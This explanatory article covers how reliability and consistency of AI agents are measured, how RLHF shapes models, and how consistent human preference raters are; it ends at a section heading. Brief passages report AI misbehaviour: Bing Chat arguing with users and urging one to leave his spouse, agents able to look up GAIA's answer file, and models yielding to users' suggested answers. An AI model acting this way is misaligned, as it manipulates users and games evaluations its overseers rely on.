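# Reliability and consistency of AI systems that learn from people and from other AI systems

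## What do reliability and consistency mean for a system that learns?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn their behaviour through training. Developers first train a model on a very large collection of text, then adjust it with example answers, ratings and comparisons. People supply some of this material and other models supply the rest. An agent is a language model that can take actions such as searching a database, editing a file or issuing a payment.

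Reliability is how dependably a system does what it should across repeated runs, ordinary changes of input, and time. Consistency is narrower and means giving the same or compatible outputs when nothing relevant has changed. When ordinary software gives a wrong answer, it usually gives the same one again, and an engineer can trace the error to a line of code. A trained model's errors can't be traced to a line of code, and the model may answer a question correctly, fail when the question is reworded, and change its answer again after an update that its developer meant for something else.

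An online shop might put a refund assistant on its website. The assistant is an agent that reads the customer's message, looks up the order, applies the shop's policy (refunds within 30 days of delivery) and either pays or refuses. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical airline's version of such an agent, which receives the same request five times, approves it three times and refuses it twice. Two customers in identical circumstances then get opposite outcomes, and the company faces a complaint and possibly a lawsuit.

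### Accuracy, consistency, robustness, calibration

Engineers defined reliability long before language models existed. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) is part of a risk framework that NIST, the US standards institute, is now revising. It takes its definition of reliability from an international standard, under which a reliable item can "perform as required, without failure", for a given time and under given conditions. The same document defines accuracy as closeness to the true or accepted value, and robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance across varied circumstances.

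As Rabanser and colleagues point out, the engineering definition requires someone to specify what counts as a failure, what mix of demands the system will meet, and under which conditions the guarantee holds. None of these is settled for the refund assistant. If it pays the correct refund after skipping the identity check, the shop and its auditor may disagree about whether it failed. Customers can type anything, and the order database and the software around the model change from month to month. Rabanser and colleagues therefore measure separate aspects of behaviour and do not claim to measure a failure rate in the engineer's sense.

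A system can be consistent without being accurate. Suppose the assistant has wrongly learned that the refund window is 60 days. It will approve every request made on day 45, however the customer words it, and every approval will be wrong.

Two assistants might each handle 60% of requests correctly but in different ways. One always succeeds on the same 60 kinds of request out of 100 and always fails on the other 40, while the other has a 60% chance of success on every kind. Both would get the same score on a test of average accuracy. With the first assistant, the shop can send the 40 kinds that fail to its staff and automate the rest. With the second, it can't safely automate any of them, and if the assistant were given the same request five times, all five verdicts would match only about 9% of the time.

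The assistant lacks robustness if it handles "cancel my subscription" but fails on "end my plan", or if it starts making errors when the order database changes its date format. A robust system can still perform poorly, for example if it is right 55% of the time under all conditions.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual success. Of the answers given at 80% confidence, 80% should be right. If the assistant reports 90% confidence on decisions that are right 55% of the time, a shop that pays automatically when confidence is above 85% will lose money steadily. Good calibration isn't enough either. An assistant that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence on every case is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the shop choose which cases to check.

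The objection that a sufficiently capable model would be reliable anyway holds only for a model that is never wrong. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that such a model is trivially consistent and can truthfully claim certainty. Below perfect accuracy, equally accurate models can differ in reliability, as the two 60% assistants do.

### Kinds of consistency

*Consistency in Language Models* (Novikova, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) reviewed research from 2019 to 2025 and found no agreed definition of consistency. Some of the definitions in use contradict each other. Asking what changed between the two outputs being compared clears up much of the confusion.

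When the same model gets the same input more than once, any difference in its output is called nondeterminism. Agents can vary between runs in more than their final answer. They may take their steps in a different order, or use fifty times as much computation on one run as on another.

Consistency across rewordings means giving the same answer when a question's wording or language changes but its meaning doesn't. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested models, with random sampling switched off, on paraphrases whose meaning the researchers had rigorously checked. The checking matters because a paraphrase that shifts the meaning may deserve a different answer. Models frequently answered the original correctly but failed on a rewording, and in many cases they did the reverse. These opposite failures partly cancel out in an average, so a benchmark score can stay steady while individual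 answers change between right and wrong.

Different questions can have logically linked answers. If the assistant tells a customer that an order qualifies for a refund, it must answer "no" when she asks whether she has missed the deadline. Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, built 350 families of five such questions. The original question in one family is whether the ground is wet, given that rain means wet ground and that rain is falling. In another version, the rule is replaced with its contrapositive (if the ground is not wet, it is not raining), and in a third, the question is whether it is not the case that the ground is not wet. GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, got 98.9% of the original questions right but answered all five versions correctly in only 60.3% of families. If the rewrites had been as easy as the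 originals and errors had been independent, it would have passed about 95% of families. Contrapositives caused many of the failures, and passive-voice rewordings caused almost none. The measure requires answers to be correct as well as compatible, so it would count a coherently wrong model as inconsistent. That can explain very little of the gap, since the model got 98.9% of the originals right. The questions come from templates, however, and customers rarely write in double negatives.

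A system's behavior can change within a single conversation as the exchange grows longer. The best-known case is Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. Over long sessions its persona drifted, it argued with users who corrected it, and it tried to persuade one user to leave his spouse. Microsoft responded by capping the length of conversations.

A regression is something that worked before a model was updated and fails afterwards. Engineers call it a negative flip when a single test case goes from right to wrong. An update that fixes five kinds of refund request and breaks four looks like an improvement on average, but it makes the system worse for customers with those four kinds of request. Drift is the broader term for any change in a deployed system's behaviour over time, intended or not.

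### How a model learns from people

Developers train most of today's assistants using a standard sequence of steps. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes these steps in detail.

In pretraining, the first stage, the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually followed more probable. The resulting model is good at continuing text, but it may not answer a question. For example, it may follow "What is the capital of France?" with similar questions about Germany and Italy.

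Supervised fine-tuning continues the same kind of training on example conversations, usually scoring the model only on the answers. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 predecessor of ChatGPT, used roughly 10,000 examples, mostly from human writers. Tülu 3, an open training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, used about a million, most of them from other models.

For many questions there is no single right answer to imitate, but a person can still say which of two answers is better. Developers collect such comparisons and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. It reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the reward r. The link between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired contests. It gives each answer a hidden positive strength and sets its chance of winning equal to its share of the two strengths combined. With the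 strength of A written as e^r(A), this becomes:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

When two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. The chance for the higher-scoring answer rises to 73% with a reward gap of 1, 88% with a gap of 2, and 95% with a gap of 3. Adding ten to both rewards changes nothing because only the gap matters, so a reward of 7 has no meaning by itself. Training minimises −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is 0.31 when the reward model scores the chosen answer one point above the rejected one and 1.31 when it scores it one point below.

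A reward model fitted with this formula does not distinguish disagreement among raters from careless rating. If 73 of 100 raters prefer a polite refusal of a late refund request to a generous approval, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is 1, whether the other 27 had a different view of good service or clicked without reading.

In the last step the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The whole procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Its objective is to maximise

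E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt and y an answer. The model in training, π, assigns a probability to every possible answer. The starting model, π_ref, is normally the fine-tuned one. E denotes the average over prompts and over the answers that π produces. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π has moved from π_ref. It is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under π to its probability under π_ref, averaged over π's answers, and it is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. The positive number β sets how strongly moving away from π_ref is penalized.

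Suppose the starting model refuses a late request half the time and approves it half the time, and the reward model scores refusal one point higher. Raising refusals to 90% adds 0.4 to the expected reward and produces a divergence of 0.37. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.04, so the change raises the overall score. At β = 2 the penalty is 0.74, so the model scores higher if it stays at 50%.

The penalty exists because the reward is a stand-in for what people want. In the version that *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, raters compare answers from the fine-tuned model. A model that moves far from it starts to write kinds of text that raters never compared, and the reward model's scores for that text are based on little evidence.

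Current recipes repeat and reorder these steps, and many add reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems. Other AI systems now take part at nearly every stage. They write examples for a student model to learn from, which is called distillation. Lambert describes 2026 recipes in which developers train around ten specialist models and then distil them all into one. Models also compare or grade answers in place of human raters, which is called AI feedback. Finally, web pages contain text that earlier models wrote for other purposes, and some of it ends up in pretraining data.

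### Where inconsistency comes from

A customer who gets two different answers can't tell what caused the difference, and the possible causes need different remedies. The feedback may have been inconsistent, with human or AI raters rewarding leniency in one example and strictness in the next, so that the model learned both. The difference may also come from the optimisation. Training can optimise an imperfect reward too far, or damage one skill while improving another, and two runs on identical data with different random seeds can produce different models. Lambert treats it as normal practice to train with several seeds and keep the best result.

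The model's other inputs are a third source. Before the customer's message, the refund assistant receives a system prompt, the standing instructions that its operator writes. It may also receive the date, a copy of the policy page and the result from the order database. Any of these can change while the model stays the same.

The serving software that runs the finished model also introduces variation. It normally picks each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Setting the temperature to zero removes this deliberate randomness, but some accidental variation remains. Computers round as they add, so the same numbers summed in a different order can give slightly different totals, and the order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. If two candidate tokens are nearly tied, the rounding decides which one is picked, and that choice affects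 the rest of the answer. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times at temperature zero and still found low outcome consistency, though the reasoning models they tested offer no temperature control and ran at default settings.

Sources of inconsistency also act together. Contradictory feedback may leave the assistant about equally likely to approve or refuse a late refund, and a rounding error is then enough to change its answer. An engineer who repeats the request with the model and all its inputs held fixed will find that the serving software causes the difference, but a model that had learned a clear rule about late refunds would have given the same answer despite the same rounding errors.

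### When variation is welcome

Someone who asks for ten names for a café wants ten different names, and probably ten new ones on the second try. The temperature setting adjusts how much the answers vary. An agent that tries several routes to a solution may also cope better with an unexpected obstacle than one that always follows the same plan, though it is harder to audit. Novikova and colleagues count personalised answers among the possible benefits of lower consistency. However, an assistant that explains the refund policy briefly to one customer and at length to another is arguably responding to a relevant difference between them, and so isn't being inconsistent.

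They also suggest that inconsistent outputs can lead users to check what they read. That could work in a classroom, where students compare answers, but it is much less convincing for the shop, where each customer sees only one decision.

How much variation is tolerable also depends on whether a person reviews the output before it takes effect. A programmer who reviews an agent's suggestions can reject the bad ones, so an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may still be useful. Rabanser and colleagues judge that the same agent could be unacceptable when it acts alone. The refund assistant acts alone. Its tone and the length of its explanations can vary freely, but its decision should depend only on the order and the policy.

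## How is consistency measured, and how consistent are current systems?

A shop can test its refund assistant for consistency by giving it the same requests several times and counting the correct decisions. Different ways of turning those counts into a score can rank the same two systems in opposite orders.

### Scoring repeated runs

Let p be the chance that an agent solves a particular task on any one run. If the runs are independent, all k runs succeed with probability p^k, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. The metric pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k runs succeed, averaged over every task in a test, and pass@k is the chance that at least one succeeds, averaged the same way.

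Programmers tend to use pass@k, because they can run ten attempts through automatic tests and keep one that works. An agent handling a customer's refund request gets only one attempt. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for this kind of work. The benchmark simulates customer service, with a language model playing the customer and an agent that has a policy document and tools for reading and changing a database. The agent passes if it leaves the database in the one correct state and tells the customer what she needs to know.

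Rabanser and colleagues measure outcome consistency as the average of (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the agent's probability of solving a given task. A task contributes 1 if the agent always solves it or always fails it, and 0 if the agent solves it half the time.

Suppose agent A always solves 90% of tasks and always fails the rest, while agent B solves every task with probability 0.9.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
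|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| pass@5 | 0.90 | 0.99999 |
| pass^5 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Outcome consistency | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Expected outcome consistency score from five runs | 1.00 | 0.71 |

B looks better than A on pass@5 and much worse on pass^5. The last row differs from the one above it because a tester doesn't know p and has to estimate it from the share of successful runs. Luck moves that share away from p in both directions, and squaring turns the extra spread into a higher score. With K runs per task, the expected score is

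(2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K

With five runs, B's expected score is 0.64 + 0.36/5 = 0.712, and with twenty it falls to 0.66. An agent that flips a coin on every task should score 0, but its expected score with five runs is 0.2.

Yao and colleagues' estimate of pass^k doesn't have this bias. If an agent succeeds on c of n runs, they estimate pass^k as C(c, k)/C(n, k), the share of all possible sets of k runs in which every run succeeded. With six successes in eight runs, 15 of the 28 possible pairs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.54. Squaring the success rate would give 0.56.

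A low pass^k can mean that an agent is inconsistent or that it is bad at the tasks. An agent that always fails scores 0 on pass^k and 1 on outcome consistency. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts customer-service tests to Southeast Asian languages, separates inconsistency from low ability by dividing pass^3 by accuracy. A has a ratio of 1 and B has a ratio of 0.81.

Real agents fall between having the same chance of success on every task and always solving the same tasks. In 2024, GPT-4o solved about 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks on a single run. Yao and colleagues measured its pass^8, the average chance of solving a task in all eight runs, at about 25%. Pass^8 would have been 2% if GPT-4o had had a 61% chance on every task, and 61% if it had always solved the same tasks. So GPT-4o could solve a fair number of tasks nearly every time, but it couldn't reliably repeat many of its other successes.

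### Paths, costs and rewordings

Rabanser and colleagues measure trajectory consistency, or how similar an agent's steps are from run to run, in two ways. The first compares how often each type of action occurs, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a measure of the distance between two probability distributions). The second compares the order of the actions by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, then dividing by the length of the longer one. Both measures are averaged over all pairs of runs of a task.

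On one run, the refund assistant might look up the order, check the policy, verify the customer's identity and pay the refund. On another, it might verify the identity first and then do the rest in the same order. Both runs contain the same actions, so the score for the mix of actions is 1. Moving the identity check takes one deletion and one insertion in a sequence of four actions, so the order score is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5.

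One consistency score for resource use is exp(−r). To find r, divide the standard deviation of each resource (money, time and tool calls) across runs by its mean, then average these ratios. An agent that uses the same amount of each resource on every run scores 1.

Prompt robustness is a system's accuracy on paraphrased instructions divided by its accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. A system that handles 80% of the original requests correctly and 68% of the paraphrased ones scores 0.85. Because the ratio compares two averages, answers that become right after paraphrasing offset answers that become wrong.

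### Fifteen models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues applied these measures to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. They tested the models on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning, and on the airline part of τ-bench. They used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

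Besides running every task five times, the researchers tested each agent on five paraphrases of each task, on versions with renamed fields and reformatted dates, and with simulated tool failures. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Their overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and a measure of how well stated confidence predicted success. They report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster.

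Accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of releases. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench but barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. On the study's online dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Part of this difference comes from the scales. Robustness, which makes up a third of the overall reliability score, ranges from 0.84 to 0.99, so it had little room to rise.

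Outcome consistency on the dashboard ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. Using five runs inflates these scores, and correcting for that gives a range of roughly 0.44 to 0.84. At the corrected levels, if an agent runs the same task twice, one run succeeds and the other fails about 28% of the time for the least consistent agent and 8% for the most consistent. The metric records only success or failure, so two different wrong answers count as agreement.

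These figures come from the final version of the paper, published at ICML in 2026. An earlier preprint used a formula that overestimated the variance by a factor of 5/4 for five runs. As a result, any task with mixed results got a negative score, which the software set to zero. A task with four successes in five runs scored 0 under the old formula and scores 0.36 under the new one. The range of 30% to 75% that circulated with the preprint is therefore out of date. The researchers also blocked several ways agents could find GAIA's answers, including online copies of the answer file.

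Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways of solving a task and so vary more between runs. If accuracy is a rough guide to size, the dashboard results fit this explanation better for the paths agents take than for their outcomes. The most accurate agent scores 0.63 for the order of its actions, while one with 28% accuracy scores 0.75. But the four most accurate agents all score above 0.8 on outcome consistency. The only other agent to reach 0.8 is the least accurate, which solves 17% of tasks and will usually get the same result on repeated runs because it usually fails.

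Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. The best agent's stated confidence was off by an average of 7 percentage points, and the worst agent's by 64. Some of the improvement may have come from higher accuracy alone, since an agent that claims 80% confidence on everything becomes better calibrated as its accuracy rises towards 80%.

The researchers also tested whether an agent's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. They took every pair of one success and one failure and measured how often the agent had been more confident about the success. Chance would give a score of 0.5. The dashboard's scores range from 0.54 to 0.75, and the most accurate agent scored lowest. That agent's confidence would give a shop almost no help in finding the one decision in five that needs checking.

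#### How agents coped with paraphrases and faults

The paraphrases imitated the way people type, with typos, abbreviations, missing words and little punctuation. In τ-bench the simulated customer kept up this style for the whole conversation. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.96, so the most sensitive agent lost about a quarter of its accuracy when requests were reworded. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues think this is because a customer-service request allows only a few valid actions, whereas a slightly different reading of a GAIA question can lead an agent to run a different web search.

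The agent with the best paraphrase score, 0.96, also has the worst outcome consistency, 0.55. Its average accuracy held up under rewording, even though its individual results were the least repeatable of the fifteen agents. Some of the accuracy lost under rewording may be due to errors in the paraphrases. GPT-4o wrote them, and the reported clean-up removed stray formatting and very short outputs, which wouldn't catch a paraphrase that had dropped a detail.

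Nearly all the agents did well when tools failed, but the test was easy. The software injected a fault into 20% of calls. According to the published pseudocode, it then tried up to three times to recover, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%, so only about 2% of calls would have returned a fault to the agent.

The researchers acknowledge that the two benchmarks cover a small part of what agents do, that they tried only one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) on each, and that other metrics would be reasonable. They warn that agents tuned for accuracy may need a temperature above zero and be less reliable. The 26 airline tasks are also a small sample for comparing models.

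### Does capability make reliability redundant?

Capability makes reliability fully redundant only at perfect accuracy, but a model could be good enough well before that. In *New Paper*, a blog post about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan consider whether users could tolerate an agent that is wrong 1% of the time, even if its errors were completely unpredictable. They think users could not, at least when the agent acts alone and the stakes are high. They would want between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy before they stopped treating reliability as a separate concern, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track to get there.

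The objection holds for outcome consistency, which can't be lower than 0.96 at 99% accuracy, however the errors are spread across tasks. But a shop that handles 100,000 refunds a year would still make 1,000 wrong decisions, and what it can do about them depends on whether they occur on recognisable kinds of request or the agent reports low confidence when it makes them. More accurate agents haven't reliably given that kind of warning so far, as the most accurate agent's near-chance score shows.

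In the same post, the three researchers concede that progress on reliability isn't necessarily slow just because it is slower than progress on accuracy. If the preprint's trend continued in a straight line, agents would reach full reliability in about three years. The researchers don't expect a straight line, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. The 24 months of data can't confirm or rule out this expectation.

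### Reliability over a conversation

Users often leave details out of their first message and add them later. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how this affects models. They took 600 instructions from tests of programming, database queries, tool use, arithmetic, table captions and summaries, and broke each into pieces. A language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. In one example, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that two melt every 15 minutes.

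Across 15 models, performance was 39% lower on average when the user gave an instruction in pieces over several messages than when the user gave it all at once. As a control, the researchers put all the pieces into a single message as a list. Performance was then 95% of what it was with the original instruction, so the rewording explains little of the drop. In a smaller test with two models, splitting an instruction into two messages was enough to cause problems.

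Laban and Hayashi ran each case ten times. They defined a model's aptitude as the 90th percentile of its scores, and its unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Spreading an instruction over a conversation reduced aptitude by 16% and increased unreliability by 112%. The best and worst runs of the same conversation differed by about 50 points on a 100-point scale.

These definitions make the split between aptitude and unreliability look sharper than it otherwise might. Four of the six kinds of task are pass or fail, and on those a model gets full marks for aptitude and the worst possible score for unreliability whether it succeeds in two, five or eight of ten runs, so almost any fall in the success rate shows up as unreliability. Still, the models could solve most of these problems on a good run. When they failed, they had often guessed at missing details, offered a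 full solution too early, and kept building on it after the user supplied the facts.

Setting the temperature to zero reduced unreliability by 50% to 80% when the instruction came in one message. It helped little in conversations, where a gap of about 30 points remained even when the simulated user's temperature was also zero. Repeating everything the user had said so far in each new message raised GPT-4o's score from 59% to 65%, compared with 93% when it got the full instruction at the start.

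The simulated conversations aren't typical of real ones, but their setup favored the models. The user always eventually supplied all the necessary information, and a conversation ended as soon as the model gave a correct answer, so a model that guessed early got several chances.

The models in that study, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now old, but newer work still finds the problem. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested systems that look up documents before answering, and found that they too became less accurate and less reliable over several messages. But at least one model kept nearly all of its single-message performance.

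In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026), six models wrote code and then revised it as a user made further requests over eight turns. Between 40% and 73% of tasks lost some behaviour that had worked earlier in the conversation. For five of the models the largest losses came at the second or third turn, and later turns rarely repaired them.

A user can also make a model inconsistent by suggesting an answer. *Stop Listening to Me!* (2026) tested this in medical dialogues where a model had at first declined to answer. Some models then accepted right and wrong suggestions at nearly the same rate, so switching to the right answer was little evidence that they had recognised it. The largest models were the worst at sticking to a decision not to answer.

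### Success rates on longer tasks

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by the time a human expert would need to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it is predicted to succeed 80% of the time.

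According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs a model around eight times on each task, then fits an S-shaped logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the time the task takes a human. The more steeply the curve falls, the closer together the 50% and 80% horizons are. If a model's odds of success halve whenever the task doubles in length, for example, its odds are 1 to 1 at the 50% horizon. An 80% success rate needs odds of 4 to 1, so the task must be a quarter as long. A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would then have an 80% horizon of 3 hours and a 99% horizon of about 7 minutes.

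The 50% figure has grown very quickly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. By early 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, although *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide because the model could solve some of METR's hardest tasks.

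In May 2026, METR's chart of the task length at which models succeed half the time reached sixteen hours with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objected that success half the time is a low bar and doesn't address reliable performance. He noted that the chart for 80% success has the same general shape but much lower values, and that there are no figures for 95% or 99%. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse on the tasks that called for judgement than on coding.

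Neither horizon measures how consistent a model is across repeated runs of the same task, because a model that always solves the same half of all four-hour tasks has the same 50% horizon as one with an even chance of solving each task.

The fitted curve may also have the wrong shape. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models, while difficulty rose fairly steadily outside that range. An 80% horizon between 2 and 30 minutes is therefore hard to estimate precisely, because a small change in a model's ability would change it a lot.

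Work inside companies may be harder than the benchmark tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam looked at OpenAI's data on its own research work. Naam found that the length of task OpenAI's systems completed with 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted, and attributes the difference to the messiness of real work, where nobody has selected the tasks for being easy to check.

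## How consistent is the human feedback that systems learn from?

When two people compare the same pair of chatbot answers, they often disagree about which is better. Researchers usually report agreement between raters as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. For preference data they tend to use a weighted version, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

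Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual ratings behind two public datasets whose publishers had released only the combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, each rated by four people, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.27. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, each rated by three to five people, with a kappa of 0.39. Excluding pairs that every rater considered tied or only slightly different, raters disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's.

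Some published figures are much higher. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, report a kappa of 0.89 for 40,000 comparisons. They recruited specialists and checked their work, but they also filtered the ratings. For each comparison they kept the three ratings that agreed best, and they dropped the comparison if those three were still more than two points apart on a scale from −3 to 3. If five raters give +2, +2, +1, −2 and −3, this rule keeps the first three and records +2. The two ratings that favored the other answer are discarded, so they don't lower kappa. HelpSteer2's preference ratings reach 0.88 after the same kind of filtering, against 0.39 for its unfiltered helpfulness scores, although the two figures come from different rating tasks.

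Zhang and colleagues also examined samples of the divided pairs to find out why raters had disagreed. Raters most often disagreed about how long an answer should be, which played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Vague prompts played a part in about a fifth of cases, and mistakes in an answer, which one rater may notice and another miss, in 14% and 24% respectively. A case could have several causes, and the researchers agreed only moderately on which ones applied (kappa was just under 0.6). They conclude that most disagreement comes from taste. But a single rating can't show whether someone who chose the shorter answer consistently prefers short answers or would have chosen the longer one the next day.

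### Four causes that look alike

Suppose the shop asks people to score its refund assistant's replies out of 100, and one rater gives a polite refusal 80 while another gives it 20. This disagreement has at least four possible explanations, which call for different responses.

Inconsistent ratings may come from a careless rater, whom developers can detect by including items with an obvious answer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a chatbot that simply repeated the user's words, and a rater who scored this reply 47 on one occasion and 1 on another. Developers can also swap the order of two answers, because a rater who always clicks the first one will appear to change their mind.

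A rater may also have no opinion but give a score because the task requires one. Survey researchers call this a non-attitude. Converse found in 1964 that when people answered the same political questions at different times, their answers were only weakly related. Researchers can test for non-attitudes by repeating an item exactly, after enough other items that the rater won't remember the first score. If the scores vary widely on something nobody would have strong feelings about, such as a greeting, the rater probably had no opinion.

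Other raters construct a preference on the spot from whatever consideration comes to mind. They may think of the policy when they read "late request" and of the customer when they read "request from a loyal customer's family". Rewording an item without changing its meaning tests for this. In a well-known example, people choose differently when an outcome is described as a 90% survival rate rather than a 10% mortality rate.

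Finally, the two raters may really disagree. Each then gives much the same score when the item comes back or the wording changes, and the gap between them remains. But they might still be answering different questions. One may take "helpful" to mean informative and the other may take it to mean comforting, and both can apply their reading consistently. To detect this, researchers compare groups of raters who score most items alike and look for items on which the groups diverge, or they ask raters what they thought the question meant. A clearer question would remove this kind of disagreement, but it wouldn't settle a real difference over how strict a shop should be.

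Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that non-attitudes and constructed preferences can produce identical scores. They distinguish the two partly by judging whether the content gives anyone a reason to care.

### What happens when the same person rates twice

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these patterns in two datasets. In PRISM, people talk to language models and score the replies. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the same 150 prompts, most of them deliberately borderline, for harmfulness from 0 to 100.

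The researchers searched for pairs of very similar items that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. By this definition, 20% of 683 pairs in PRISM and 36% of 673 pairs in PluriHarms were inconsistent. Some of the differences in PRISM scores may have been deserved, because only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical replies. In the same paper's robustness check, which covers nearly 44,000 PRISM pairs, 55% were inconsistent. That rate is almost the same for loosely similar prompts as for identical ones, which suggests that it partly reflects differences between the replies.

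The strictest test left 44 cases in which a rater gave clearly different scores to the same prompt and reply from the same model. One rater scored "Hi there! How can I help you today?" as 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as errors in carrying out the task and one as a real but unsettled view. They classed every case that involved a greeting or similar small talk as a non-attitude, but this is nearly true by definition, since they used the type of content to decide the class. They studied only inconsistent cases, so the 44 cases can't be used to estimate how often people rate an identical reply consistently.

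The rewording test compared each rater's scores on three pairs of PluriHarms prompts that were judged equivalent. The two scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a request for much the same thing in different technical terms. Three pairs is a very small sample of wordings, and only one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent.

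#### The 18.6% figure

To find out how inconsistency affects combined labels, Ghafouri and colleagues also grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated how much each person's scores varied within a theme. They divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's scores. A ratio near 1 means that a person's scores within a theme vary as much as their scores do overall.

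The researchers report that filtering out the raters with high ratios flips the majority verdict of harmful or harmless for 18.6% of prompts and shifts average ratings by 13 points. Both figures are higher than their detailed results support. The 13 points are the gap between the average ratings of the steadier and less steady halves, so dropping the less steady half would move the overall average by about 6.6 points. The 18.6% comes from a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took a majority vote. Compared with drawing from everyone, 17 of the 150 verdicts changed when the simulation drew only from the steadier half, and 11 changed when it drew only from the less steady half. Filtering out the less steady half therefore changed 11% of verdicts (17 of 150), while the published 18.6% matches the two counts added together (28 of 150).

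The more consistent raters were also stricter, and the researchers take this as evidence that inconsistency biases labels towards permissiveness. Another explanation is possible, because the ratio used to measure consistency can't separate a rater who wavers from one who draws finer distinctions. PluriHarms deliberately includes mild and serious prompts on the same themes. Someone who gives 10 to a question about preventing self-harm and 95 to a request for methods therefore has highly variable scores within that theme, while someone who gives 90 to anything that mentions self-harm looks consistent.

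None of these results measures the feedback that AI companies collect privately. Ghafouri and colleagues chose the two datasets because they contain repeated or similar items, which most preference datasets lack. Raters in both datasets gave scores out of 100, while much RLHF data consists of choices between two answers, and the PluriHarms raters scored prompts rather than answers. Company raters may also have more training and clearer instructions. The researchers accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is plainly better. They didn't train a reward model, so they leave open whether filtering would improve one.

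### What errors do to a reward

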